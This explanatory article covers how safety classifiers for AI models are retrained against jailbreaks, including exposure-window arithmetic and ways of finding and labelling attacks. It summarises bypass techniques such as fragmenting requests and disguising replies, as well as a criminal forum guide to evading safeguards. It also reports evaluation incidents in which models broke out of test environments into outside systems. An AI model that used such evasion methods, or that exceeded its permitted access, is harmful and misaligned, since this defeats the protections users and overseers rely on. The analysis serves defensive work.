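# Label lag and retraining cadence in continually updated safety classifiers

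## What safety classifiers do and why they have to be updated

A safety classifier, often called a guardrail in the literature, is a model that judges whether an AI system should block a request or a reply. It is separate from the main model and usually far smaller. AI companies run these classifiers alongside chatbots and coding agents to stop misuse, including jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a system to give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers also train the main model to decline dangerous requests, and they search usage records afterwards for patterns of misuse.

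A blocked request can be sent to another model rather than refused. When a cybersecurity classifier fires on a request to Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, the request goes to a less capable model, according to the company's announcement *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier scores the user's prompt before the main model answers. An output classifier scores the reply, often in pieces while the main model is still writing, so the system can stop the reply midway. An exchange classifier scores the reply together with the prompt that led to it.

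The choice matters because a classifier that sees only half of a conversation can miss harm that is clear from the whole. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers got past Anthropic's earlier pairing of an input classifier with an output-only one. Some split a harmful request into fragments and scattered them through innocent material, so that the prompt looked harmless. Others got the main model to reply in coded wording that made sense only to a reader who had seen the prompt. Testers hired to break the system found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pairing, and 2 in 226,000 against an exchange classifier. The second rate is about half the first, though the comparison is rough because it rests on only two vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier also used about 50% more compute.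 Anthropic's later production system therefore starts with a check that needs very little compute, and runs the more demanding classifier only on the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the first check flags as suspicious.

### Scores, thresholds and rare attacks

A classifier produces a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system blocks the input. The threshold determines two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier blocks. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it lets through, and the true-positive rate is one minus this. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful inputs but also more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

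Moving a classifier's threshold to lower one error rate raises the other, so a fair comparison holds one of them fixed. In several of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through.

A rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its classifier has a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It stops 990 attacks and misses 10. It also blocks 0.1% of the 9,999,000 harmless requests, which comes to about 10,000. Only 9% of its blocks are correct. In general, if π is the share of attacks in the traffic, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, the share of blocks that are correct (the precision) is

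precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

With the traffic and the true-positive rate held as above, the result depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked per day | Attacks stopped per day | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 990 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 990 | 50% |
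| 0.001% | about 100 | 990 | 91% |

Raising the true-positive rate to 100% would stop ten more attacks a day but wouldn't prevent any wrongful blocks. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that monitors computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-alarm rate, cutting the detection rate to 70% lowered that share only to 58%. Axelsson feared that the officer on duty would learn to ignore the alarms.

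Current detectors have the same problem when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that look through an AI agent's record of actions for signs that an attacker has taken it over. One of them ranked a random attack above a random harmless session 88% of the time. When 2% of sessions were attacks, it still raised 12.2 false alerts for each true one. They also audited eleven published evaluations. In the test sets that included both classes, 16% to 86% of the examples were attacks or anomalies, and the problem barely shows at those rates.

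When a blocking classifier produces a false positive, it refuses a user with an honest question. An earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited how widely the company could use it; the newer one refused 0.05%. On the imagined service, those rates would mean 38,000 and 5,000 refusals a day. False positives also make updating harder, because anyone looking for new attacks among the blocked requests has to sort through ten harmless requests for each real attack.

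### Concept drift

A classifier's error rates change after release through concept drift, which is change over time in the inputs it sees or in how those inputs relate to the right label. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) formally defines drift as a change in p_t(X, y), the joint distribution of inputs X and labels y at time t. A change in p(X) means people are sending different things, while a change in p(y|X) means the same text now deserves a different label.

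Safety classifiers face changes both in the inputs they receive and in the rules that determine the correct labels. The security company Sangfor runs one for business customers, and *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users began rewriting harmful requests in classical Chinese. The intent was familiar and the correct label was unchanged, but the inputs no longer resembled anything in the training data. The paper also mentions newly regulated content, where the rule changes but the text may not.

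Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In the summer of 2026, it rewrote the rules that define what its biology classifier should catch, built new training data from them and retrained the classifier. This cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). After a revision like that, some stored training labels are wrong, and collecting more recent traffic will not correct them.

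Research on jailbreaks often sets this second kind of drift aside. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the label of a given prompt never changes, which is reasonable for a fixed list of harms but not once the operator edits the list. The two kinds of drift also differ in practice, because a monitor can detect a change in the inputs without any labels, whereas a change in p(y|X) usually shows only once somebody has labelled new examples.

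Drift also varies in speed. In abrupt drift, the distribution switches at once. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist until the new one takes over, and in incremental drift, a single pattern keeps shifting. Piet and colleagues found that the widely shared jailbreaks of 2023 changed slowly, but fast enough to degrade a fixed detector within months. They expected that a radically different technique would eventually appear and that their method of slow adaptation would not cope with it. When drift is gradual, the existing classifier still recognises most of what arrives and its scores remain useful, but the scores may be worthless against a sudden new attack. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) therefore proposes running a second detector beside the ordinary classifier. This detector signals when the mix of incoming attacks has changed enough to need a response, and does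 not judge whether individual prompts are jailbreaks.

### Drift caused by an opponent

Most of these difficulties were familiar to people who filtered email. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Tom Fawcett (2003) criticized researchers for treating spam as a fixed text-classification problem, although live filtering is much messier. The daily share of spam in one user's mail ranged from 32% to 90% within a single month. Losing a real message was far worse than seeing an advertisement. Some spam topics were perennial, others returned each year, and others came in bursts. In April 2003, for example, a campaign advertised playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted", and its vocabulary soon lost most of its value as a clue. Spammers also adapted to the filters, breaking up telltale words with punctuation once filters began to search for them. Fawcett's suggested responses included "simply speeding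 up the deployment cycle".

The comparison with spam has limits. Spam was often the majority of mail, while attacks on an AI service are a small fraction of its traffic. Missed spam is a minor annoyance, but Anthropic thought a missed attack involving biology could be catastrophic, so it blocked nearly all biology questions at first. The recipient of missed spam can also report it, whereas a person whose jailbreak works has little reason to do so.

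In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) distinguish adversarial drift from other drift in three ways. It changes only the malicious inputs, it depends on the particular classifier in use, and its purpose is to defeat that classifier. An attacker can pose as an ordinary customer, submit trial inputs, note which ones pass, and produce many more like them. The two attacks on Anthropic's earlier system fit this description well, because fragmenting the request and disguising the reply work mainly against classifiers that examine requests and replies separately.

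So an update that would correct ordinary drift only gives an attacker a new target. Retraining can also fail completely if, as Sethi and Kantardzic describe, attackers know enough about the training data to imitate harmless inputs perfectly. Retraining on the same features then cannot separate the two classes, and the defender has to find new information. Adding the prompt to the output classifier's input seems to be an example of using such information.

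Evading a classifier can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack that combined fragments with disguised output, and to 49% under another. The gap suggests that a patient attacker can find disguises that reduce accuracy less. Piet and colleagues assume an attacker who is unaware of the detector, so the slow drift in their data may be a poor guide to what a determined attacker would do.

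### Why the classifier is the part to update

Piet and colleagues say that retraining a frontier model is so slow and expensive that the safety training of deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. Developers can update a separate classifier faster. Ming and colleagues report that fine-tuning Sangfor's 1.7-billion-parameter classifier takes about six hours on eight graphics processors. If a new version turns out badly, the operator can go back to the old one without changing the main model.

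Some classifiers, however, depend on the main model. The first check in Anthropic's production system is a linear probe, a weighted sum over the main model's internal activations. It takes almost no extra compute because the main model has already computed those activations, but it is specific to that model. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) examined classifiers built on embeddings, the numerical representations that a model makes of text, and found that they failed badly once simulated changes shifted the embeddings by 1% to 2%. It recommends retraining such classifiers every time the underlying model is updated. Operators who use them therefore have to retrain for model updates as well as for new attacks.

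### The update cycle

The cycle starts when somebody uses an attack that works, perhaps without anyone else knowing at first. The company detects it when a customer complains, an outside researcher reports it, the company's own testers find the same trick, or a monitor detects unusual traffic. A person or a trusted process then has to decide whether the input was harmful. Label lag is the time between an input's arrival and the arrival of a trustworthy label for it. The data-stream literature calls this verification latency, and *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as infinite for an input that never gets a label.

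Once they have labels, engineers retrain the classifier. The retraining cadence is how often they do this, or what event triggers it. They then test the new version on both the new attack and everything the old version handled correctly, and finally release it. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The exposure window runs from the first use of an attack until a classifier that stops it is live everywhere, so a delay at any stage lengthens it.

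At Sangfor, one such gap was requests for help with gambling. Ming and colleagues mention a bank noticing that the classifier had let such requests through. On a test set for that threat, the version live at the end of March 2026 caught 43% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones. The version retrained for the threat caught 99% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. When Sangfor's staff did all the work by hand, each new threat took them from a few days to a couple of weeks, and they could handle three or four a month. In the two months from April 2026, fifteen threats needed attention, about twice as many as the staff could have handled by hand.

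## Measuring the exposure window

Sangfor's figure of a few days to a couple of weeks per threat covers the work its staff did. It leaves out the earlier period when the classifier was letting gambling requests through and nobody at the company knew. An exposure window that starts at first use includes this period, so an operator measuring the window has to record several moments for every attack.

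Security writer Bruce Schneier introduced the term "window of exposure" for software flaws in his newsletter Crypto-Gram (2000). He defined the window as staying open until users have installed the patch, not just until the vendor has written it. Similarly, a retrained classifier blocks nothing while it is still in testing.

### Timestamps and stages

Six timestamps divide the window into five stages. The table applies them to an imagined company that needs 5 days to notice an attack, 3 to label it, half a day to train and 2 days to test and release.

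| Stage | Begins when | Ends when | Weekly retraining | Daily retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | the attack first works | the company notices it | 5 days | 5 days |
| Labelling | the company notices it | a trustworthy label exists | 3 days | 3 days |
| Waiting | the label exists | the next training run starts | 3.5 days on average | 0.5 days on average |
| Training | the run starts | the run ends | 0.5 days | 0.5 days |
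| Testing and release | the run ends | the new version is live everywhere | 2 days | 2 days |
| Whole window | | | 14 days | 11 days |

Writing D, L, Q, R and S for the five durations in order, the window is

W = D + L + Q + R + S

The label lag of the first successful input is the detection time plus the labelling time, which is 8 days here. If a company sells its model through several cloud platforms, the platforms may switch to the new classifier on different days. The window closes when the last platform switches, so that date is the last timestamp.

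Only the waiting stage depends directly on the retraining interval, T. A label that arrives u days after the last run waits T − u days for the next one. If labels are equally likely to arrive at any point between runs, the average wait is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (T − u) du = T/2

and the longest is T. With weekly retraining the wait therefore adds 3.5 days on average and 7 at worst, and the whole window ranges from 10.5 to 17.5 days.

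This average is correct only if labels arrive at random times, and they may not. If reviewers finish their batch every Monday afternoon and training starts every Monday morning, each label waits almost a week. Moving the run to Monday evening would save more than six days without any extra training. The formula also assumes that the first run succeeds. If a share p of new versions fails testing and each failure means waiting for the next scheduled run, the average delay grows by T·p/(1 − p). With weekly runs and one failure in five, this adds 1.75 days.

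Retraining daily instead of weekly requires seven times as many runs and shortens the window by 21%, from 14 days to 11. Retraining continuously would save only another half day, because the other four stages take 10.5 days in total. A team that needs 2 days to test each version would have to test two versions at once to keep up with daily runs. If it can test only one at a time, it can release every second day at best, and the window is 11.5 days. Noticing attacks in 2 days instead of 5 would also save 3 days while still retraining weekly.

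*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies adapt their defences to each new jailbreak after seeing a handful of examples. It treats timely identification and timely response as separate conditions. The distinction matters because a company with an excellent training pipeline can still have a long exposure window if attacks go unnoticed or labels sit in a queue.

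### Growth in the use of an attack

The length of the window is a poor guide to the damage unless one also knows how often people used the attack while it was open. In a later essay on his website, Schneier on Security, Schneier suggested plotting danger against time and taking the area under the curve as the window of exposure. For a classifier, the number of successful uses of the attack per day is a usable stand-in for danger.

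Suppose an attack starts at u₀ uses a day and its use doubles every d days. Adding up the uses over a window of W days gives

N(W) = u₀ · (d / ln 2) · (2^(W/d) − 1)

If use starts at 10 a day and doubles every 3 days, a 14-day window allows about 1,060 successful uses and an 11-day window about 510. Daily retraining shortens the window by a fifth but cuts the misuse roughly in half. The size of this effect depends on how fast the attack spreads:

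| Doubling time | Reduction in total use when the window falls from 14 to 11 days |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 88% |
| 3 days | 52% |
| 7 days | 34% |
| 30 days | 24% |
| No growth | 21% |

The formula depends only on the total length of the window, so saving a day at any stage has the same effect. Detecting the attack a day earlier, for example, brings every later stage forward by a day and removes the last day of the window, when the attack is used most. The share of uses that fall in a stage therefore doesn't show how much shortening that stage would help. In the 14-day example, 39% of all uses fall in the 2 days of testing and release and only 9% in the 5 days before detection, but saving a day in either stage prevents the same number of uses.

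Growth also makes the average window misleading. Under weekly retraining, a label that arrives just before a run gives a window of 10.5 days and about 450 uses, while one that arrives just after a run gives 17.5 days and about 2,400 uses. Averaged over all arrival times, there are about 1,180 uses per attack, 12% more than the average window of 14 days would give. With daily retraining, the average stays close to 510 uses because the window hardly varies. Comparing the two schedules by their average windows would therefore slightly underestimate the benefit of daily retraining.

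### The attack cycle at Facebook

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) plots the number of messages sent per hour in a phishing attack on Facebook. The attackers began with a small set of accounts and sent messages with a link to a fake page. Some recipients entered their passwords there, and the attackers used those accounts to send more messages, so the volume grew exponentially within a couple of hours. Facebook's system detected the attack in hour 8 and responded at once. The volume fell as the company returned the stolen accounts to their owners.

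People have to pass a jailbreak on, because it does not take over accounts that then spread it. The hours on Facebook's graph therefore don't indicate how fast a jailbreak spreads.

Stein and his colleagues divide the contest between attacker and defender into four phases. In Attack, nobody has noticed the attack yet. In Detect, the defender knows about it and is still preparing a response, which includes training a model and loading it onto the live servers. In Defense, the response works and the attacker may not have realised. In Mutate, the attacker is looking for a way around the response. The exposure window covers the first two phases, and the defender wants these to be short and the other two long.

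An operator in this cycle should also record when a modified version of the attack first gets past the new classifier. If every window lasts 14 days and every fix then holds for 28, some version of the attack is working a third of the time. If fixes hold for only 7 days, some version is working two thirds of the time, and cutting the window to 11 days lowers that only to 61%. Facebook tried to make its fixes last by hiding them from attackers. A suspected phisher could still see the messages he had sent, but the intended victims could not. Facebook also preferred to build its classifiers on features that are hard for an attacker to change, such as network addresses, rather than on the wording of a message.

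Stein and colleagues argue that speed can matter more than accuracy. They would rather have a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. This assumes that the attack grows a hundredfold in a day, doubling about every 3.6 hours. For the slower attack in the earlier example, one more day at the end of a 14-day window allows about 290 further uses. On a service with 10 million requests a day, an extra percentage point of false positives would wrongly block about 100,000 requests over the same day. Responding a day sooner doesn't by itself justify the higher false-positive rate, though it may be justified if the attack is dangerous enough.

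### What phishing campaigns show about detection

*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang et al., 2020) measured the full exposure window for phishing websites. Phishing pages often load images or scripts from the site they imitate, or send the victim there afterwards, so the imitated company's servers record the visit. The researchers worked with a large financial company to collect these records from October 2018 to September 2019. After cleaning, they had 19.4 million events, including 4.8 million from visitors the company could match to an account. They then compared the visit times with the time each phishing address first appeared in a list of known phishing pages.

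On average, the first victim arrived 8 hours and 44 minutes before detection and the last one 12 hours and 26 minutes after it, a window of about 21 hours. 63% of the victims visited before detection. Victims here are people whose accounts an attacker later entered or used for fraud, so the count leaves out visitors who noticed the trick and left.

The attack continued after detection because browsers still had to start warning their users. The researchers estimated the effect of the warnings by comparing victims who used browsers with built-in protection with victims in all browsers. One hour after detection, attacks were 72% as effective as before, and after two hours they were 44% as effective. The warnings took about seven hours to reach their full effect. People kept falling for the pages during those hours, which correspond to testing and release for a classifier.

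The first report from a recipient came late, on average 9.6 hours after a campaign's first email, and Oest and his colleagues concluded that companies should use such reports only as a secondary way of finding attacks. User reports of jailbreaks are likely to be even rarer.

The 21-hour average poorly represents the attacks that reached most victims. When Oest and colleagues grouped the addresses by domain to count pages from the same campaign together, the average duration rose to 13.55 days. The largest tenth of the attacks accounted for 89% of visits by known account holders. The biggest campaign ran for 259 days and drew about 145,000 such visits through 41 reported addresses on one hacked website. When the researchers reported pages from the most sophisticated campaigns, the attackers had often moved to a new address on the same server by the time browsers blocked the old one.

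If operators of a safety classifier count every rewording of a jailbreak as a new attack, each one has a short exposure window and the average looks good, even though the same technique may have worked for months. It is better to keep one record per technique and leave it open until the variants stop working too. The record should also include the number of successful uses, so that one large attack is not obscured by many small ones. Attacks that are still open need to stay in the statistics with their duration so far, because an average over closed cases leaves out those that take longest to fix.

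The study covers only one company, and it misses phishing pages that load nothing from the company's servers and never send visitors back there. It captured 39% of the known phishing hostnames aimed at the company. It also looked at only the week before and the week after each address was reported, which limits how much very long attacks affect the averages.

### Counting from first use

Detection is the hardest stage to measure, and many records start only when the company learns of the attack. In the worked example, this shortens the recorded window from 14 days to 9. It also hides improvements in detection. If the company cut detection time from 5 days to 2, total use of the attack would halve, but the recorded window would still be 9 days.

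In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) measured retrospectively how long zero-day attacks, which exploit software flaws before they are publicly disclosed, had gone on before disclosure. They identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, then searched the download histories of 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for the first appearance of each file. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had known were exploited that early. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range from 19 days to 30 months. These figures are minimums because the download records began in February 2008.

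An operator can do the same with a classifier by running the retrained version, once it recognises an attack, over stored traffic to find when similar inputs first got through. The daily counts also give an estimate of the doubling time, which is used in the formula for total use. Because attacks are rare, most of the hits will be harmless requests, and somebody has to check the earliest ones by hand. The classifier may miss an early variant that looks different enough, so the date is again the latest possible start.

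The search can go back only as far as the stored traffic. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes intrusions that stayed hidden for nearly 400 days and points out that companies that keep logs for 90 days cannot see how such an intrusion began. If the earliest hit lies at the start of 90 days of stored traffic, the accurate entry for the exposure window is "at least 90 days". Other dates sometimes put an upper limit on the window. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after its release, so the bypass that Amazon reported could have worked on the public service for at most three days, even though the new classifier did not go live until 1 July.

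Mandiant's figures also suggest that skilled attackers stay hidden longer. In its 2025 investigations, the median time before a victim noticed an intruder was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. An AI company's average could hide a similar difference, since people who share jailbreaks for fun are easier to find than people with a serious purpose, who have good reason to keep quiet.

Measuring from disclosure or from the patch can produce negative numbers. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average time to exploit a software flaw was 63 days in 2018. By 2025, Kutscher reports, it had fallen to an estimated minus 7 days, meaning that attackers were on average using flaws a week before a patch existed. A defender who measured from the day of the patch would miss that week.

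### How bypasses spread

A constant doubling time is a simplification, because use of an attack can stay low for months and then jump when the method becomes public. Bilge and Dumitras found that 15 of the 18 zero-day attacks in their data each hit fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks on these flaws grew by a factor of up to 100,000. Exploits for 42% of the flaws disclosed in the period they studied appeared within 30 days of disclosure.

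Something similar happened with a set of jailbreaks in 2026. *Cato CTRL Insights* (Maor, 2026), a report from the security company Cato Networks, describes a user of a Russian-language cybercrime forum who posted a free guide to bypassing the safeguards of Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, on 13 March. He said he was new and wanted to build a reputation. Another user confirmed in a detailed reply that the methods worked, and others built on them. On 21 June the original poster returned with an automated tool that used the bypasses to find weaknesses in websites. He offered free access to the first fifty testers and looked for partners to help him make money from it.

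The product came exactly 100 days after the guide. Maor calls this interval dangerously short, and it may be for a company that has to rebuild its defences, but it is long compared with the 14-day window in the worked example. A company that saw the guide on the day it appeared could have retrained its classifier many times before June, provided the classifier could learn to recognise the methods at all. The account doesn't show how many people used the methods or which ones still worked in June, so it can't be used to calculate a doubling time. The methods were also in use before 13 March, since the guide's writer claimed that his income already depended on them.

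A jailbreak can gain users faster once it is sold as a product, because customers need no skill in jailbreaking. Anyone working from a guide has to understand the method and make it work, whereas a tool can gain users as fast as its seller finds customers. Two of the four scores in Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks cover this. One rates how much effort it takes to turn a jailbreak into a working attack, and the other rates how easily an attacker can get hold of it. Before there is enough traffic to measure, an operator could use these scores to guess which attacks will spread quickly.

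### When time is the wrong measure

All of these calculations assume that harm builds up with use. That is reasonable for spam and for phishing, where the defender can often still prevent the loss after someone visits the page. Oest and colleagues found that 7.4% of the known account holders who visited a phishing page later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.2 days after the visit. The financial company could use that time to secure the account, and during the study the researchers passed on tens of thousands of visits for this purpose. An AI company can suspend a user, but it cannot take back an answer the user has already read.

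If a single answer is enough for serious damage, the relevant measure is the chance that at least one person able and willing to cause it gets an answer. Suppose one successful use in 1,000 comes from such a person. The chance is then about 65% over the 14-day window, with its 1,060 uses, and about 40% over the 11-day window. The shorter window halves the misuse but reduces this chance by less than half. If the share is one in 100, the chance is above 99% for both windows, so the three days make practically no difference.

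Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their proposal, writing that relying only on rapid response may be inadequate where one malicious output can directly cause substantial harm. They expect it to work better where each failure does little damage. The company has time to notice and close the gap if an attacker needs the jailbroken model for weeks of work, but not if a few exchanges are enough. It would also help if people usually tried a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for anything dangerous, because the company might then see the method while it was still doing little harm. But an attacker who knows that the company is watching has good reason to skip that step.

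## Finding new attacks and getting them labelled

Detection and labelling take 8 of the 14 days in the worked example, more than the other three stages together. Both depend on people finding a few attacks in a very large amount of traffic.

### Where examples come from

Red teams, testers who attack a system on the company's behalf, can find an attack before anyone has misused it. Their examples come already labelled because the tester knows what he was trying to get. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). A universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests.

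Other tests have taken far longer and found less. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* describes 183 people who spent more than 3,000 hours attacking one of Anthropic's classifier systems. None of them got answers to more than five of the ten test questions. Anthropic then tried 10,000 jailbreaking prompts written by a language model, and 4.4% worked, compared with 86% when the classifiers were off. That gave the company about 440 labelled misses. Still, a red team finds only attacks that its members think of or their software generates, and a test that ends at release can't find attacks that people invent afterwards.

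Old attacks are worth trying again on each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security company 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The company's counts for two earlier models were 130 for Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8. Running a library of known attacks is quick and gives labels at once, but it doesn't find new attacks.

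Outside researchers can also find attacks quickly. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and within two days a researcher had got it to help with explosives and dangerous chemistry, according to GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology. Anthropic benefits from that speed only if the researcher reports the jailbreak. It takes reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws to companies. A good report includes a prompt that works, which saves reviewers most of the effort. But the programme covers only cybersecurity, so the explosives jailbreak would have had to be reported another way. People who can sell a bypass also have less reason to report it.

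Users quickly notice when a classifier wrongly blocks them, but they seldom see somebody else's successful jailbreak. Business customers, like the bank that noticed Sangfor's gambling gap, are a partial exception because they are responsible for what their chatbots tell people. But their complaints describe a bad answer rather than the technique behind it, and engineers still have to find the conversation.

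Threat intelligence, which includes monitoring criminal forums and markets, can reveal a method before many people use it. Trade press reports can come much later. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) described what appears to be the commercial tool that followed the Russian-language guide to bypassing Claude Opus, but it was published on 21 July, 130 days after the guide. Forum monitoring also misses methods that people share privately, and a post may describe a technique without giving prompts, in which case testers have to reproduce it before there is anything to label.

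The last source is stored traffic. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* says that by 30 July it had found three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation. According to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company scanned about that many transcripts to identify four evaluations in which a model had reached the open internet. These were test runs rather than jailbreaks, but the difficulty is the same, because the search had to pick out about one transcript in 120 million. The search took days once Anthropic knew what to look for, and it began only because OpenAI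 had disclosed a similar problem.

### A report marked "resolved"

A report shortens the exposure window only if somebody acts on it. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item from 5 December citing an article in IEEE Spectrum, relays a security researcher's complaint that Anthropic did not act on his. In July, he and colleagues from CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, had described seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. He told Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market debut, he retried one, which he calls Inception. He says that exactly the same prompts still worked and that Anthropic did not answer his messages. The debut was on 19 November, according to Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, so the retest came about four months after July.

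The attack may be older than that. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes a jailbreak called "Inception" that affected Claude and seven other services. CERT notified Anthropic on 6 March 2025 and published its note 50 days later, having received no statement from the company. If this is the same jailbreak, it was working about 20 months after Anthropic first heard of it. The note lists Anthropic's status as unknown, so it's unclear whether the company had changed anything by then.

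In its general public statements on jailbreaks, Anthropic invites reports and says that it backs up its classifiers with access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. Its draft severity scale, which covers only cybersecurity, gives the lowest rating to any jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools, however easily it works. CERT also called the two jailbreaks in its note "low severity on their own". A similar judgement could explain a slow response to a prompt that produces a recipe for a petrol bomb. It would be a weaker justification for a slow response to one that produces advice on enriching uranium, which the researcher says he also obtained, though not necessarily from Claude.

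The word "resolved" is also ambiguous. It may mean only that somebody closed the ticket, or that a fix worked until a later model undid it. An operator can avoid this by closing a report only when the original prompts fail on the live system, and by rerunning them after every release.

### One-sided feedback

If reviewers look only at requests that the classifier has blocked or flagged, they never label the attacks it misses. This one-sided feedback makes the classifier look better than it is.

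On the imagined service with 10 million requests a day, the classifier stops 990 attacks and misses 10. Suppose a new technique adds 200 attacks a day and the classifier stops only 5% of them. Reviewers who read every blocked request find 1,000 attacks instead of 990, which looks like an ordinary day. But missed attacks have risen from 10 to 200, and the true-positive rate has fallen from 99% to 83%. Retraining on the reviewers' labels helps little, because only ten examples a day come from the new technique.

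The main model never answers a blocked request, so reviewers have to judge it by the prompt alone and can't check whether the answer would have been harmful.

Some traffic may not pass through the classifier. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Reviewing the classifiers' flags could not have found an attack in those exchanges.

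The simplest remedy is to review a random sample of the requests that got through. If a share q of them are attacks, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a service misses 200 attacks among roughly 10 million requests a day, reviewers who read 1,000 random requests a day would find one about every 50 days. If it misses 10, finding one would take nearly three years. As a rule of thumb, finding zero attacks in n random samples means with 95% confidence that missed attacks make up less than about 3/n of requests. Even after 30 days of finding nothing, the service could still be missing 1,000 attacks a day. A random audit is therefore better for estimating an upper limit on missed attacks than for discovering new techniques.

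Reviewers find more missed attacks if they sample heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 10,000 requests a day score just below the threshold, and 8 of the day's 10 ordinary misses are among them. Reviewers who read 500 of these requests a day will find an attack every two or three days. Because they read one request in 20, each attack they find represents 20 missed attacks. They should still review some low-scoring traffic, because the classifier may give a new kind of attack a very low score.

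Another remedy is to check the main model's replies, where harm may be obvious even if the prompt was disguised. Piet and colleagues did this when they needed harmless prompts from WildChat. They had Mistral, a small open model, answer each prompt and ran OpenAI's moderation tool over the answers. They read the 1,200 prompts whose answers were flagged and found 54 jailbreaks, about one in 22. The 54 amount to one in 365 of the full set of about 19,700 prompts, so the check made each review about 16 times as productive. It may have missed some jailbreaks, since nobody read the prompts whose answers passed. An output check also fails when the attacker gets the model to reply in coded wording.

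### Detecting an attack by its effect

A harmful answer doesn't prove that the prompt was a jailbreak. Models sometimes answer plainly worded harmful requests, and moderation tools can flag innocent uses of words like "wound". Piet and colleagues therefore tested whether a suspect prompt reliably produced harmful answers, a method they call active monitoring.

The system first runs the output check and keeps only prompts that drew a harmful answer. A language model then separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt, which may be a reusable jailbreak. It did this correctly 95% of the time. Next, the system inserts ten other harmful requests into the remaining text, one at a time, and sends each resulting prompt to Mistral. Each request belongs to a different category of harm, such as violence or self-harm, and the researchers' test models normally refuse them all. If Mistral answers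 requests from at least five categories, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak.

Counting categories rather than harmful answers avoids mistaking a prompt that always produces the same harmful content for a reusable jailbreak. A long role-play prompt, for example, can produce the same violent story whatever request goes into it. All ten answers are then harmful, but they fall into one category, so the prompt doesn't count. If the prompt contains no jailbreak at all, the model should refuse most of the ten requests.

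At a 1% false-positive rate, active monitoring found 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. The paper's introduction gives the true-positive rate as 4.1%, but its tables show that this is the share of the first group that monitoring missed. On the same data, the researchers' classifier, which they retrained every week, found 99.8% of all attempts.

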